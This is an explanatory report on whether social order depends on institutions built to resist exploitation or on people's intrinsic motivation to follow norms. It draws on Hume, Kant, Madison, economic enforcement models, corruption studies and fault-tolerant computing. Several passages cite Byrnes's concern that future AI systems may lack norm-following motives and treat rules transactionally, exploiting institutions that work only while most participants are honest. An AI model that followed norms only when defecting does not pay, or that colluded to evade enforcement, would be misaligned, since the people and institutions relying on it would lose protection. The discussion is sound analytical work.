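# Does social order rest on institutions that resist exploitation, or on people's motivation to follow norms?

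## The two accounts and what they disagree about

Social order is the condition in which most people can rely on others to follow shared rules most of the time. It needs explaining because so many people could profit from breaking those rules, yet most taxpayers pay, most judges do not sell their verdicts, and most soldiers do not loot the treasury. On one account, social order rests on institutions whose incentives and checks would hold even if everyone were selfish. On the other, real institutions are adequate but imperfect, and they hold because most people want to follow the rules and see rule-breakers punished. Political philosophers have long disagreed about this, and economists and behavioural scientists have since supplied much of the evidence. The disagreement has recently returned in arguments about artificial intelligence.

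A clerk in a tax office approves refunds, and she could approve one to her cousin's account. One explanation for why she doesn't is that large refunds need a second signature, the computer keeps a log, auditors check a sample of cases, and thieves go to prison. But each of these safeguards depends on another person. The second signatory could take a share, the technician who maintains the log could delete a line, and the auditor could accept a bribe, as could the prosecutor who ought to charge the auditor. Another explanation is that the clerk never seriously considers stealing. She would be ashamed, and the colleague whose signature she needs would be outraged rather than tempted. In a decent tax office both explanations are usually true, so an ordinary day on which nobody steals is not evidence for one over the other.

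In this report, an institution is a lasting set of rules and roles, such as a court, a tax office or a market, together with the people who run it. A tax office therefore includes its clerks and auditors as well as the tax code. A norm is a shared rule of conduct that members of a group expect each other to follow and are ready to enforce by disapproval or punishment. A defector is anyone, officials included, who breaks a rule when it pays. (The security writer Bruce Schneier also counts people who challenge a norm on moral grounds, according to *Book Review*, a review of his *Liars and Outliers*.) Intrinsic norm-following means keeping a norm because one wants to, even when breaking it would pay and nobody would notice. A tax clerk would show it by keeping to the rules on an evening when the log is down and her colleagues have gone home, even if she could gain by breaking them.

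### Hume, Kant and Madison

In *Of the Independency of Parliament* (about 1741), the Scottish philosopher David Hume accepts a maxim of earlier political writers that whoever designs a government should assume every man is a knave who pursues only his private interest. The constitution must then direct that interest toward the public good, because otherwise citizens are protected only by their rulers' goodwill, which amounts to no protection. Yet Hume finds it strange that the maxim should be "true in politics" but "false in fact".

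Hume's explanation of the oddity bears more on the present question than the maxim does. He argues that honour is a great check on individuals but a much weaker one on people who act as a body, because a man who serves his party can be sure of its approval and soon learns to ignore the complaints of opponents. Selfishness doesn't quite explain his behaviour, since he still cares what people think of him, but fewer people's opinions now count. Hume's other reason concerns voting. An assembly does what its majority wants, so if private interest sways 51 members out of a hundred, the result is the same as if it swayed them all.

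Even in the essay best known for the knave maxim, Hume's example depends on honest members of Parliament as well as self-interested ones. The House of Commons controls the money, and he thinks it could strip the Crown of its powers by attaching conditions to one grant after another. It holds back because doing so would go against most members' individual interests, since the Crown has many offices to hand out. But this patronage secures only some of the votes the Crown needs. Hume says the Crown gets its way only "when assisted by the honest and disinterested part of the house".

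Immanuel Kant went further in *Perpetual Peace* (1795), arguing that even a nation of devils could set up a state, provided they could reason. He was answering people who thought a republic could work only for angels. As Kant described the problem, each member of a group needs general laws for his own preservation but is secretly inclined to exempt himself from them. The constitution must make these private inclinations check one another, so that people behave in public as if they did not have them, without anyone having to become a better person. Kant thought such a constitution must be possible, but he did not specify one.

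Kant also went further than Hume, who offered his maxim as advice to designers of institutions and denied that it described people. Kant made a claim about how order actually arises, which evidence could count against. He held that existing states, even badly organised ones, already came close in their outward conduct to what right requires, and that inner morality was certainly not the cause. He thought a people acquires a good moral culture once it has a good constitution. This leaves a gap, because someone has to set up the institutions that govern the devils, and that person is presumably as self-interested as they are. Kant partly acknowledged the problem in an appendix, where he wrote that a legal order can count on no beginning except force, and that one can hardly assume the lawgiver's moral sentiments will lead him to let the people make their own constitution.

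James Madison argued both sides of this question within a week, in newspaper essays defending the proposed constitution of the United States. In *The Federalist 51* (6 February 1788), written under the pen name Publius, he asked how to keep the branches of government from absorbing one another. He answered that written rules were not enough, and that the people who run each branch need both the legal means and a personal motive to resist the others. An official who defends the powers of his office should also be defending his own position. As Madison put it, "Ambition must be made to counteract ambition." The essay then describes further checks: a legislature with two chambers elected in different ways, a veto for the executive, state governments beside the federal one, and a country so large and varied that no single interest can easily form a majority. Madison described this policy as using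 rival interests to make up for the lack of better motives. He still considered dependence on the voters the primary control, and called the other devices "auxiliary precautions".

The other half of Madison's case concerns the voters. In *Federalist, no. 55* (13 February 1788), he answered the worry that a House of Representatives with sixty-five members would be small enough to corrupt. Some of his reply concerns safeguards, such as the watchfulness of the state legislatures and the rule that members could not take up any federal office that Congress had created, or made better paid, during their term. But much of it concerns character. He could not conceive that Americans, in their present temper, would choose sixty-five or a hundred men disposed to treachery and then repeat the choice every second year. He pointed out that the Congress that led the country through the revolution had met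 in secret and held the country's fate in its hands, yet had not betrayed it. He concluded that human nature has enough depravity to call for distrust and enough good to justify some confidence, and that republican government presupposes the good qualities more than any other form does. If people were as bad as the constitution's most suspicious critics claimed, he argued, only despotism could restrain them.

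The two essays do not contradict each other. A system of checks can reduce the need for virtue without eliminating it, and Madison seems to have believed this. He left open how much virtue the checks need to work, and the modern dispute is largely about that question.

### The dispute in its present form

The vocabulary of the modern version comes from computer security. In *The Security Mindset*, Bruce Schneier (2008) writes that engineers think about how to make a thing work, while people with a security mindset think about how somebody could make it fail. One of his examples comes from a student who collected her serviced car from a dealership by giving the attendant her last name. Most customers would be pleased at how easy that was, but someone with a security mindset would immediately ask whether anybody who knew the owner's name could take the car.

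The distinction matters because a tax system has to survive people who look for its weakest point and exploit it, while a bridge only has to survive the storms that happen to come. *Security Mindset and Ordinary Paranoia*, a dialogue on the same theme, argues that an attacker can search through possible states of a system that its designer never imagined and pick out harmful ones that would rarely arise by chance. An office that has run for years without a loss may therefore have sound controls, or it may never have employed anyone who looked for a way around them.

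Steven Byrnes, an AI safety researcher, applied this way of thinking to whole societies in *6 reasons why “alignment-is-hard” discourse seems alien to human intuitions, and vice-versa* (2025), building on an earlier exchange with Matthew Barnett. He calls it "Security-Mindset Institution Design", which means designing institutions to work even if any participant, or any group acting together, tries to exploit them. Byrnes thinks that real governments and economies do not meet this standard and could not. In his view, we live with good-enough institutions, which competent defectors could exploit but which work while most participants are honest. He thinks these institutions are sufficient because almost all people are intrinsically motivated to follow and enforce norms, a motive he traces to an innate brain reward.

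He roughly estimates "almost all" at about 99 per cent, but his argument doesn't depend on the exact number. If 99 tax officials in a hundred are honest and willing to go to some trouble to expose the hundredth, the office can find its thieves and dismiss them. If the proportions were reversed, thieves would be in charge of enforcing the same rules.

His opponents on this point reply that checks and balances can make institutions stable against defectors, and that economists understand in some detail how the prospect of future dealings and the threat of punishment keep self-interested people following the rules. The strongest version of that reply appeals to self-enforcing rules, which everyone, including the enforcers, finds it in their own interest to keep. Kant was confident that rational devils could find such rules, but Byrnes says that no society has ever had them and that inventing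 them is a pipe dream. He allows in a footnote that superintelligent machines might manage it among themselves.

Many people hold a view between these two. Schneier, in *Liars and Outliers*, his later book on trust, says that we control selfish behaviour through a combination of our own prosocial impulses and pressures from society. Technology Liberation Front's *Book Review* (2012) lists these pressures as moral, reputational, institutional and security systems. Reputational pressure doesn't fit neatly into either account. A clerk may protect her reputation because she wants a promotion or because she cannot bear her colleagues' contempt, and an observer would have trouble telling which.

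### Three questions that run together

People who argue about social order often fail to separate three questions: what sustains it with the people who now hold office, what a designer of institutions should assume about the people who will hold office, and what would happen if the participants changed.

Hume could consistently give different answers to the question about existing people and the question about design. Suppose that a tax office employs a thousand clerks, of whom 990 would never steal. Calling the staff honest would be right about nearly all of them, but a refund system designed on that description would lose whatever the other ten could steal, which could be a great deal if one of them controls the payment software. The Freeman's *Is Every Man a Knave?* attributes a similar argument to the economists Geoffrey Brennan and James Buchanan, that we should assume politicians are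 knaves because even a few acts of knavery at the top can do so much damage. The argument depends on the size of the possible loss and doesn't require a low opinion of the average politician. In *Machiavelli's Mistake* (a 2014 draft), the economist Samuel Bowles says of economics more generally that nobody literally believes people are wholly selfish, and that theorists adopted the assumption out of prudence. The assumption may not always be prudent, since safeguards cost money and, as Bowles goes on to argue, can weaken the motives they were meant to support.

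The reverse inference fails. An office's two-signature rule does not show that its clerks would steal without it. Hume's maxim can also be sound even if no government has lived up to it, since a legislature can design a constitution for knaves and still produce one that works only for fairly decent people.

Whether order would survive a change of participants depends on what sustains it now. If the safeguards in the tax office would stop a thousand thieves, the manager can replace the whole staff without worrying about anyone's character. If they work because 990 honest people operate them, a new staff with other motives would in effect make the office a different institution. Such a change might happen because corruption spreads, or because the office recruits from a group that feels no loyalty to the state. Byrnes is thinking of AI systems. He expects future ones to lack the human motive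 to follow norms unless somebody works out how to build it in, and he infers that institutions that rely on this motive would then stop working. Someone could accept his account of people and reject his forecast about AI, or the reverse.

Byrnes contrasts intrinsic norm-following with following norms "transactionally", by which he means keeping a rule only while the selfish benefit exceeds the cost and constantly looking for ways round it. This contrast tends to hide the possibility that many honest clerks are doing neither. They may have learned honesty in offices that rewarded it and now practise it without thinking, in which case the habit could fade once the rewards stopped. Aristotle, whom Bowles quotes, thought that legislators make citizens good by forming their habits, and Kant similarly remarked that moral culture follows a good constitution, though neither said that the habit lasts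 only as long as the reward.

The three kinds of clerk behave alike while the office runs well. On the evening the log fails, the calculating clerk steals, but the clerk with the habit and the clerk with the intrinsic motive do not. If the log stays broken for ten years and the thieves get the promotions, the clerk with the habit may start stealing too. A single honest act under poor supervision therefore can't distinguish a learned habit from a lasting motive. That requires watching people for a long time after honesty has stopped being rewarded.

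## How rules can hold among self-interested people

Kant was sure that rational devils could govern themselves, but he did not work out the rules they would need. Economists have since tried to do so, using models in which people care about rules and each other only as means to personal gain. A rule that would hold among such people doesn't depend on clerks being honest or on colleagues being indignant when someone breaks it, so these models give the institutional account its strongest form.

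### Penalties

Suppose a tax clerk can gain an amount g by approving a false refund. With probability p, the office detects the fraud and she pays a penalty F but keeps the gain. The expected penalty, pF, deters her only if it is at least g. An office that detects 40 per cent of false refunds therefore needs a penalty of 2.5 times the gain, and one that detects 4 per cent needs a penalty of 25 times the gain. Making her repay the money as well lowers the required penalty to g(1 − p)/p, which makes little difference when detection is rare. At 4 per cent, the penalty must still be 24 times the gain.

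Hiring inspectors costs money and threatening larger penalties costs little, so a designer who looked only at this inequality would hire few inspectors and threaten ruinous penalties. According to *Employee Crime and the Monitoring Puzzle*, the economist James Mirrlees showed in 1974 that this "burn them in oil" solution arises naturally in some models of employment, but ideas of fairness and constitutional limits constrain what governments can do. Offenders' wealth also limits the force of fines. A clerk with 20,000 in savings cannot pay a fine of 250,000, so raising the fine to that level adds nothing to the threat.

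The alternative is to raise p. Olken's *Corruption Lecture* describes his 2007 experiment in Indonesian villages that were building roads with public money. The normal chance of a government audit was 4 per cent, and he arranged for officials to tell a randomly chosen group of villages that an audit was certain. His team then estimated theft by comparing the spending each village reported with what the road actually contained. They took core samples, asked nearby suppliers about prices, and built four short roads to learn how much material is lost without theft. Across the roads and the smaller works attached to them, audits cut the missing share of spending from about 29 per cent to 20 per cent.

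That is a substantial drop, but most of the theft continued even when an audit was certain. The p in the inequality is the probability of punishment, which an audit doesn't guarantee. The auditors found problems in 90 per cent of the villages they visited, but these were mostly procedural faults, such as missing receipts or unwritten tenders, which would not convict anyone. Relatives of project heads also became more likely to get paid work on audited projects, and the auditors did not check who had been hired. Olken thinks the evidence favours interpreting this hiring as a new form of corruption, though he calls the evidence only suggestive.

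### Repeated dealings

A penalty requires somebody to impose it. When two people deal with each other repeatedly, the one who is cheated can do so by refusing to cooperate next time. The usual model is the prisoner's dilemma, in which two players each choose whether to cooperate or defect. In the version Kuipers (2023) presents in *AI and Society*, each player gets 3 if both cooperate and 1 if both defect. If only one defects, the defector gets 5 and the cooperator gets 0. A player gets more by defecting whatever the other does, so two selfish players who meet only once will both defect and get 1 each.

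Now suppose they play round after round, and each cooperates until the other defects, then defects forever. Let the discount factor δ be the value today of one unit of payoff in the next round. It is below 1 because people are impatient and because the relationship may end. Permanent cooperation is worth 3 + 3δ + 3δ² + …, or 3/(1 − δ). A player who defects gets 5 now and 1 in every later round, worth 5 + δ/(1 − δ). Cooperating is worth at least as much as defecting if δ is at least (5 − 3)/(5 − 1), or 0.5. For perfectly patient players, δ is the chance that the relationship lasts another round, so that chance must be at least 50%.

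The threshold rises with the temptation to betray. If a single betrayal yielded 21 instead of 5, the threshold would be (21 − 3)/(21 − 1), or 0.9. Two business partners may therefore deal honestly over small sums for years until one cheats the other over the first large sum, even though neither's character has changed.

A selfish player in this model will retaliate even without a taste for revenge, because defecting is his best reply once he expects the other player to defect forever. Repetition makes cooperation possible among selfish people but does not guarantee it. If each player expects the other to defect from the first round on, both will defect, however much they value the future.

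Kuipers objects that such results are fragile and rest on implausible assumptions about what people can remember and infer. He would instead build trustworthiness into the players' payoffs, as a reward for cooperating and a penalty for defecting. This effectively drops the assumption of pure selfishness, and he admits that his solution also depends on the size of the reward and the penalty.

### Cooperation among strangers

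Kandori (1992), in *Social Norms and Community Enforcement*, showed that self-interested people can sustain cooperation even when a cheat may never meet his victim again, as in a city, and each person knows only what has happened to them. Pei (2023), in *Lecture 16*, explains how. In each round, players face a random partner in a prisoner's dilemma. They don't recognise one another and can't see what happens in other pairs. Each player cooperates until a partner defects, and from then on defects against everyone. One defection therefore spreads from the victim to later partners, and from them to others, until the cheat starts to meet defectors himself. If he cares enough about the future, that loss outweighs what he gained by cheating.

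It is hard to explain why a victim of defection would defect against his next partner. Cooperating could slow the spread of defection, which will eventually hurt him too. Kandori's solution works if people lose enough by cooperating with a defector, because the victim then wants to protect himself at once by defecting. But as Pei points out, the loss has to become implausibly large as the population grows, and a single mistake eventually destroys cooperation for everybody.

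Glenn Ellison solved much of this problem in 1994. In his version, a random public signal occasionally triggers an amnesty, after which everyone cooperates again. This makes punishment milder, so a victim is more willing to punish because he has less to fear from the defection he spreads. Cooperation can then survive occasional mistakes, provided they are rare and unrelated to each other. It is harder to sustain when some people always defect. According to Pei, someone who believes that there are many such people may have no reason to resume cooperating after an amnesty. So even among purely selfish people, order can depend on what they believe about one another's character.

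Better information makes cooperation less fragile. In *The Role of Institutions in the Revival of Trade*, Milgrom, North and Weingast (1990) began with a community of traders in which everyone knows whether their current partner broke the rules in the previous round. Honest traders punish anyone who did, and a trader who fails to punish when he should is punished too, so even people who were never cheated have a selfish reason to take part. But merchants in a large community cannot follow everyone else's dealings, so they added a judge to the model, called the law merchant, who keeps records but has no police.

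Before a deal, each trader pays the judge to find out whether the other has an unpaid judgment against him. If one then cheats, the victim can pay to bring a complaint, and the judge awards damages. The cheat can refuse to pay, but the refusal goes on his record and nobody will trade honestly with him again. Because each step costs money, self-interested traders need a reason to take it. They check each other's records because only those who have checked can complain, and because others cheat anyone who hasn't. Victims complain if the damages cover the cost of complaining, and cheats pay if their future trade is worth more than the judgment.

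These conditions can hold even when cheating is very tempting. In one example from Milgrom and colleagues, an honest trade brings a profit of 1 and cheating an honest partner brings 7. An enquiry costs 1/3, a complaint costs 3, and half of any payment by the cheat is lost before it reaches the victim. A judgment of 6 cancels the cheat's extra gain and leaves the victim 3, just enough to cover the complaint. At a discount factor of 0.9, the cheat's future trade is worth (1 − 1/3) × 0.9/0.1 = 6, so he is just willing to pay. If he valued the future slightly less, he would refuse, the victim would have no reason to complain, and the judge would have nothing to record.

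The argument so far assumes an honest judge. A corrupt one could threaten to report an honest trader as a debtor unless he paid a bribe. Milgrom and colleagues found that traders may refuse, because anyone who pays once expects demands for ever, and that the judge loses his fee for the enquiry when they do. This requires slightly more patience than before, with a discount factor of about 0.91 using the numbers above. They did not solve what they considered the hardest case, in which a trader with an unpaid judgment bribes the judge to conceal it and the two could share the proceeds of the next fraud.

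The history behind the model is disputed. Milgrom and colleagues had in mind the Champagne fairs, a centre of European trade in the twelfth and thirteenth centuries. Edwards and Ogilvie, in *What Lessons for Economic Development Can We Draw from the Champagne Fairs?* (2012), found that public institutions enforced contracts there, and that the fairs rose and declined with the policies of the public authorities. Almendares (2025), in *‘The Law Merchant,’ by Milgrom, North, & Weingast*, notes that some researchers doubt the law merchant ever existed as a legal code. Milgrom and colleagues themselves mention that the fairs controlled who could enter and locked up merchants caught cheating. The logic of the model doesn't depend on this history, but the fairs are poor evidence that trade on such a scale ever relied on reputation alone.

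### Paying the guardians

Most modern states rely on police, auditors and courts, any of whom might sell their services to offenders. Gary Becker and George Stigler proposed in 1974 to pay such officials enough that they would be afraid to lose their jobs. Olken presents the simplest version. An officer earns a wage w and could earn v elsewhere. Somebody offers her a bribe b. With probability p her employer finds out, and she loses both the bribe and the job and falls back on v. Otherwise she keeps w + b. She stays honest if

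w ≥ pv + (1 − p)(w + b), which rearranges to w − v ≥ b(1 − p)/p.

If an official is offered a bribe of 1,000 and the chance of detection is 10 per cent, she must earn at least 9,000 more than she could elsewhere for the threat of dismissal to deter her. In a long career, the state could spread this premium over many years, since dismissal would also cost her all the later instalments.

Becker and Stigler saw that such wages would make the jobs very desirable, so they suggested selling the jobs for a fee equal to the premium. Officers would then earn no more than the market rate overall. The state could even enforce honesty at almost no cost by making audits extremely rare and raising both the premium and the fee to compensate. But a high fee would, as Olken observes, encourage the state to dismiss officers without cause, presumably to resell their jobs, so officers would need protection from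 the state.

Evidence from Buenos Aires fits the wage condition reasonably well. Rafael Di Tella and Ernesto Schargrodsky compared what public hospitals paid for identical supplies before and after a crackdown on corruption in 1996. Prices fell by about 15 per cent during the first nine months, when monitoring was most intense, and were about 10 per cent below their original level in the following months. Better-paid purchasing officers got noticeably lower prices only in that later period. This roughly matches the formula, since a high wage deters nobody if there is no chance of detection and is unnecessary if detection is certain. However, wages did not change during the study, so it could only compare different hospitals, not measure the effect of a pay rise.

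The prospect of future income can deter theft even when that income would also come from theft. Paul Niehaus and Sandip Sukhtankar studied officials in an Indian employment programme who stole by adding invented workers to the rolls. According to Olken, when stealing from one type of project became more lucrative, theft from the other type declined. A plausible explanation is that the officials did not want to lose a job that had become more profitable. They behaved as selfish people should in a repeated game, although the public gained little from their restraint.

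The wage condition also shows how an office can have two stable states. Olken assumes that only honest colleagues detect corruption, so if a share c of the staff is corrupt, the chance of detection is 1 − c. The premium needed is then bc/(1 − c). With a bribe of 1,000, that is about 111 when a tenth of the office is corrupt and 9,000 when nine tenths are. If the actual premium is 1,000, the tipping point is one half. Honesty is more profitable for everyone below that point, and corruption is more profitable above it. A temporary crackdown that brings the corrupt share below half can therefore have a permanent effect.

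Byrnes would attribute the honesty of a mostly honest office to intrinsic motives, but an office of purely selfish people could behave the same way, because each would be surrounded by colleagues likely to report a theft. The model doesn't explain why those colleagues would report it. If they would lose time or friendships by reporting, they need either a reward or a wish to see the rule kept.

### Guarding the guardians

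Economists often call a rule self-enforcing if it leads to a Nash equilibrium, in which no player gains by changing strategy alone. Hurwicz (2007) argued in his Nobel lecture, *But Who Will Guard the Guardians?*, that this is not enough, because the definition usually counts only the moves that the rules allow. A taxpayer may have no legal way to lower her tax further, yet still gain by falsifying her return. Hurwicz therefore distinguished the legal game from the "true game", which includes illegal moves. Someone must make those moves unattractive, and if each enforcer also needs an enforcer, there is no end to the number required.

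Hurwicz thought the chain of supervision could end. Voters can remove a supervisor who tolerates corrupt officers, which gives the successor a selfish reason to be stricter. Guards can also watch one another in a circle, with the first guard watching the last. He described an agency whose members took bribes and passed a share up through their supervisors. Senior judicial officials eventually broke up the scheme with a sting operation, which advanced their careers and protected them from blame.

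In each case, though, enforcement also depends on something outside the chain. People had a reason to run the sting because the officials' superiors, or the public, rewarded those who exposed corruption. Voters have to inform themselves and turn out even though a single vote rarely decides anything. Hurwicz himself saw a role for ethics as well as self-interest. He believed that some people, whom he called intervenors, have ethics that rule out corruption and the power to discourage it in others. He wrote that well-functioning societies try to choose their judges and rulers from among them. He thought intervenors might be rare, but he argued that enforcement can succeed without them.

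Even an honest guard may not bother to look. Rahman (2012), in *But Who Will Monitor the Monitor?*, found a way to pay a monitor so that he does look, even when nobody else can check what he sees. In the 2010 working version, Rahman imagines a restaurant owner, Ann, who employs Bob to count the till each night and report whether the money matches the bills. If she pays him only for reporting a mismatch, he'll always report one, and if she pays him whatever he reports, he won't count. So she secretly takes money from the till on some nights. She pays him only for reporting a mismatch on those nights and no mismatch on the others. Suppose she takes money half the time, Bob's wage is 100, and the effort of counting is as bad for him as losing 10. After subtracting that effort, he gets 90 on average if he counts, compared with 50 if he guesses.

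Many organisations do something similar. American airport security staff face covert tests, some with images of bombs superimposed on their screens, and police departments have dropped wallets of marked money near officers to see whether they would hand them in. Ann's scheme fails if Bob learns which nights she has chosen. Rahman shows the same weakness in a model with a worker and a monitor, where the owner occasionally tells the worker in secret to slack off. If the worker tells the monitor, neither of them needs to make any effort. The scheme also requires Ann to keep her promise to pay, so it works only if she is honest or somebody else can hold her to the contract.

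In *The republic of beliefs*, Kaushik Basu (2019), a former chief economist of the World Bank, explains how laws can work without an enforcer at the top. Laws are only ink on paper, he observes, and have power because they change what people believe. He treats politicians, judges and bureaucrats as self-interested, just like ordinary citizens. An auditor reports a thieving clerk because she expects trouble from the prosecutor if she doesn't, and the prosecutor brings the case because he expects trouble from others if he doesn't. The law works as a focal point, which means it leads everyone to expect the same outcome. On this view, a law can only help people settle on one of the outcomes that their interests would already have supported.

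Basu's account explains how order might rest on self-interest alone, without an endless chain of guards, and why so many laws have no effect. If everyone, including officials, expects others to ignore a statute, each person does best to ignore it too. The account is less helpful in explaining how a society moves from bad expectations to good ones, since a new statute is also only ink on paper.

Acemoglu and Wolitzky, in *Sustaining Cooperation* (2020), worked out which combination of public pressure and professional enforcement supports the most cooperation. In their model, punishing is a burden to enforcers, but they benefit when ordinary producers cooperate, for example because this funds their salaries. If enforcers can punish effectively enough, the best arrangement is for them to punish an offender once, as harshly as they are willing to, and for everyone then to return to cooperating.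 Producers stop cooperating altogether only if the enforcers fail to punish, and this threat gives enforcers a reason to do so.

Acemoglu and Wolitzky show that having the public punish offenders as well can backfire, because it leaves enforcers with less cooperation to protect. Suppose that an enforcer gains 10 a year from a cooperative society and has a discount factor of 0.9. He would accept a loss of up to 10 × 0.9/0.1, or 90, to punish an offender if cooperation would otherwise collapse. If every offence also led the public to withdraw half its cooperation for good, this would halve what he had to protect, so he would accept a loss of no more than 45. Some public pressure, such as ostracism, is useful, however, where the means of punishment are weak. Relying on enforcers also makes accidents less dangerous, because cooperation collapses only if an enforcer fails as well as a producer.

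### Pirates and prison gangs

Criminals who govern themselves are closer to Kant's devils than tax officials are. The economist Peter Leeson studied early eighteenth-century pirates in *An-arrgh-chy* (2007). They lived by robbery, and no court would enforce an agreement between them. Yet crews wrote articles that fixed each man's share of the plunder, compensation for injuries and punishments for breaking the rules. They elected their captains and could depose them. The captain commanded in battle, but a separately elected quartermaster controlled the provisions and divided the plunder, so the captain had little chance to cheat his men. Leeson argues that pirates separated these powers because a predatory captain would have cost them money.

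David Skarbek made a similar argument about California prisons in *The Social Order of the Underworld* (2014). While prisons were small, inmates relied on an informal convict code and on knowing one another's reputations. As the population grew, this became impossible, and gangs took over much of the enforcement. A gang is responsible for its members' debts and behaviour, so an inmate can deal with a stranger if he knows which gang the stranger belongs to. Gang membership therefore serves some of the same purpose as the law merchant's records. The gang also has a selfish reason to discipline a member who doesn't pay, because otherwise people would stop trading with all its members.

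Both cases are good evidence that people can keep order among themselves without a state and without much regard for outsiders, but weaker evidence that people with no prosocial motivation at all could do so. The convict code was a set of norms, and gangs demand loyalty and recruit largely along racial lines. Pirates swore to their articles, and the historian Marcus Rediker has stressed the solidarity of crews who had suffered under brutal merchant captains. A man who robs strangers may still be ashamed to rob his shipmates. Leeson and Skarbek show that the rules served the interests of pirates and prisoners, but they can't show that self-interest alone would have been enough, because both groups always had loyalties as well.

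### Where the models fail

Self-interested people cooperate only if they could lose something later by defecting. If two such players know that round 100 is the last, they will both defect in it, since nobody can retaliate afterwards. They will then defect in round 99 too, because defection in round 100 will follow whatever they do, and the same reasoning applies to every earlier round. An official who is about to retire is in a similar position. A pension that she would forfeit on conviction can give her a reason to follow the rules, provided somebody will still investigate her after she leaves. Acemoglu and Wolitzky also cite a 1989 model by Jack Hirshleifer and Eric Rasmusen in which a form of ostracism supports cooperation even when the number of rounds is fixed.

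Conspiracies are harder to deal with. In a Nash equilibrium, no player can gain by changing strategy alone, but several may gain by changing together. Hurwicz's three guards keep each other honest only until they agree to divide the treasure. Designers of fault-tolerant computer protocols therefore state in advance how many conspirators the guarantee can withstand, but courts and tax offices have no such figure. Selfishness is a partial remedy, since conspirators have reason to betray one another. The US Department of Justice, as Rahman notes, gives immunity to the first cartel member who comes forward with evidence, and police departments have used corrupt officers to report on others.

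Informers, however, need to be safe from retaliation. *Corruption, Intimidation, and Whistle-blowing* (Chassang and Padró i Miquel, 2014) analyses a game in which a corrupt agent can threaten the person who monitors him. If the authorities act only when they receive a report, the agent can infer from their action that somebody has informed on him, and if there is only one possible informer, he knows whom to punish. Responding more strongly to reports can therefore make it easier for him to silence the informer. The authorities may do better to investigate some cases without any report, so that an investigation is weaker evidence that somebody informed, although they then spend money on cases in which nobody has complained.

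None of these remedies works against someone strong enough to ignore every penalty. Acemoglu and Wolitzky acknowledge in a footnote that enforcers might use violence to rob producers, and treat this as similar to the problem of getting enforcers to punish correctly. That is reasonable while enforcers live off what producers create, because producers can threaten to stop producing. An army that funds itself from an oil field has much less to lose if they stop. If it gains nothing from other people's cooperation, it will give up nothing to preserve it, however highly it values the future.

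## What it costs to design against every participant

The clerks, traders and judges in the economists' models are selfish but predictable. A designer who knows that a clerk wants money can calculate what will keep her honest, but he can't do this for a clerk who wants to wreck the office or has secretly agreed with colleagues to share the proceeds. Computer engineers have to plan for such participants, because someone who hijacks a machine may make it do anything. In some cases they know exactly how many of these participants a system can withstand.

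### Agreement among liars

Sometimes several computers must act on the same information even if one of them fails. The hardest failure to handle is a faulty machine that sends conflicting information to the others. *The Byzantine Generals Problem* (Lamport, Shostak and Pease, 1982) describes this as a problem facing an army whose generals communicate only by messenger, and some of whom are traitors. The loyal generals must all follow the same order, and if the commander is loyal, it must be the order he gave.

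Three generals cannot guarantee this if one may be a traitor. Suppose a lieutenant receives an order to attack, and the other lieutenant tells him that the commander said to retreat. Either his colleague is lying or the commander gave two different orders, and he can't tell which. He must attack, because the commander may be loyal. By the same reasoning, a lieutenant who receives an order to retreat must retreat, whatever his colleague tells him. A treacherous commander can therefore make one loyal lieutenant attack and the other retreat.

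With a fourth general, each lieutenant can compare three reports and follow the majority. Tolerating f traitors takes at least 3f + 1 generals, so a system of a hundred machines can tolerate 33 that behave in any way, but not 34. The checking also takes many messages. In the method that Lamport and colleagues describe, the generals repeat what they heard to one another, then repeat the repetitions. This takes 9 messages for four generals and one traitor, 156 for seven generals and two traitors, and 3,609 for ten generals and three. Later algorithms need far fewer messages, but none can work when a third or more of the generals are traitors.

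Unforgeable signatures help because a traitor can no longer misreport an order he received. Lamport and colleagues showed that loyal lieutenants can then agree on an order however many traitors there are. But if the group decides by majority vote, the loyal members must still outnumber the traitors. *Reaching Agreement in the Presence of Faults*, by Pease, Shostak and Lamport, accordingly says that surviving f faults with signatures takes 2f + 1 machines, so a hundred machines could survive 49 faults.

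No group that decides by vote can therefore be security-minded in the strictest sense, since a large enough conspiracy can outvote everyone else. The limits also hold only if the number of participants is known. If an attacker can add two hundred machines of his own to the original hundred, it no longer matters that all the original ones are honest.

### Selfish and hostile participants together

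Under the one-third limit, every departure from the rules counts as a fault, so the limit is useless for a group in which everybody would cheat if they gained by it. Aiyer, Alvisi and colleagues (2005), in *BAR Fault Tolerance for Cooperative Services*, dealt with this by sorting participants into Byzantine, altruistic and rational. A Byzantine participant may do anything, because it is broken or hijacked, or because it has aims the designer doesn't know about, such as harming the other users. An altruistic one follows the rules exactly, even when it would gain by breaking them. A rational one breaks them if and only if it gains by doing so, and the designer knows what it counts as a gain.

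Aiyer and colleagues used the model to build a service whose members keep backup copies of one another's files. It doesn't need any altruists. As long as at most (n − 2)/3 of the n members are Byzantine, the rest can all be selfish. That allows 32 Byzantine members in a group of 100, or 166 in the student dormitory of 500 that they had in mind.

Some cheating is easy to prove. If a member signs a promise to store a file and later signs a reply containing the wrong data, the two messages together prove he broke the promise. A member who just doesn't answer is harder to deal with, because outsiders can't tell whether he is ignoring a request or his accuser never sent it. The protocol lets other members refuse to serve him in return. Where the rules allow a choice of replies, it makes the unhelpful reply take as much work as the helpful one, so that nobody saves effort by stalling. Members can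 also impose extra work on anyone who answers late. These are also sensible remedies for officials who stall applications instead of refusing them.

The guarantee depends on generous assumptions about the selfish members. They must benefit from the service in the long run, expect the worst from Byzantine members, and follow the rules when they have nothing to gain by breaking them. They must also never collude, because Aiyer and colleagues count colluding members as Byzantine. If 200 of the 500 students agreed to cheat together, the guarantee would no longer apply, even if each of them was only trying to save disk space. The service can do without altruists among its members only if it can trust an outside authority, such as the university's identity system, to decide who may join.

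### The price of having no gatekeeper

Bitcoin has no such authority. Its blockchain is a shared record of payments that anyone can help maintain anonymously. Giving each participant one vote would not work, because an attacker could create thousands of fake participants. Bitcoin relies on computing work instead. Participants called miners compete to add a block of payments about every ten minutes, and the winner earns a reward. If two versions of the record conflict, participants accept the one with more work behind it.

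Somebody with more computing power than all the honest miners together can therefore rewrite recent history. He pays for something, waits for delivery, and then publishes a version of the record in which he never paid. Budish (2024), in *Trust at Scale*, derived the cost of preventing this in three steps:

1. Miners keep joining until their costs use up the reward. If N units of computing power each cost c per block, and the reward for a block is p, then Nc = p.
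2. An attacker needs A times the honest miners' power, where A is more than 1, for a time t measured in blocks. This costs him A × t × Nc, which must exceed the value V that he could take.
3. Substituting p for Nc gives p > V/(A × t).

Budish's main example assumes that sellers wait an hour before delivering and that the attacker spreads payments over another hour. The cheapest attack then uses about 1.43 times the honest power for about 14 blocks. This makes A × t about 20, so the reward for every block must be at least 5 per cent of V. With 52,560 blocks a year, the minimum rewards total about 2,600 times V annually. Protection against a $1 billion theft would cost about $2.6 trillion a year, and protection against a $40 billion theft would cost about as much as the world produced in 2023.

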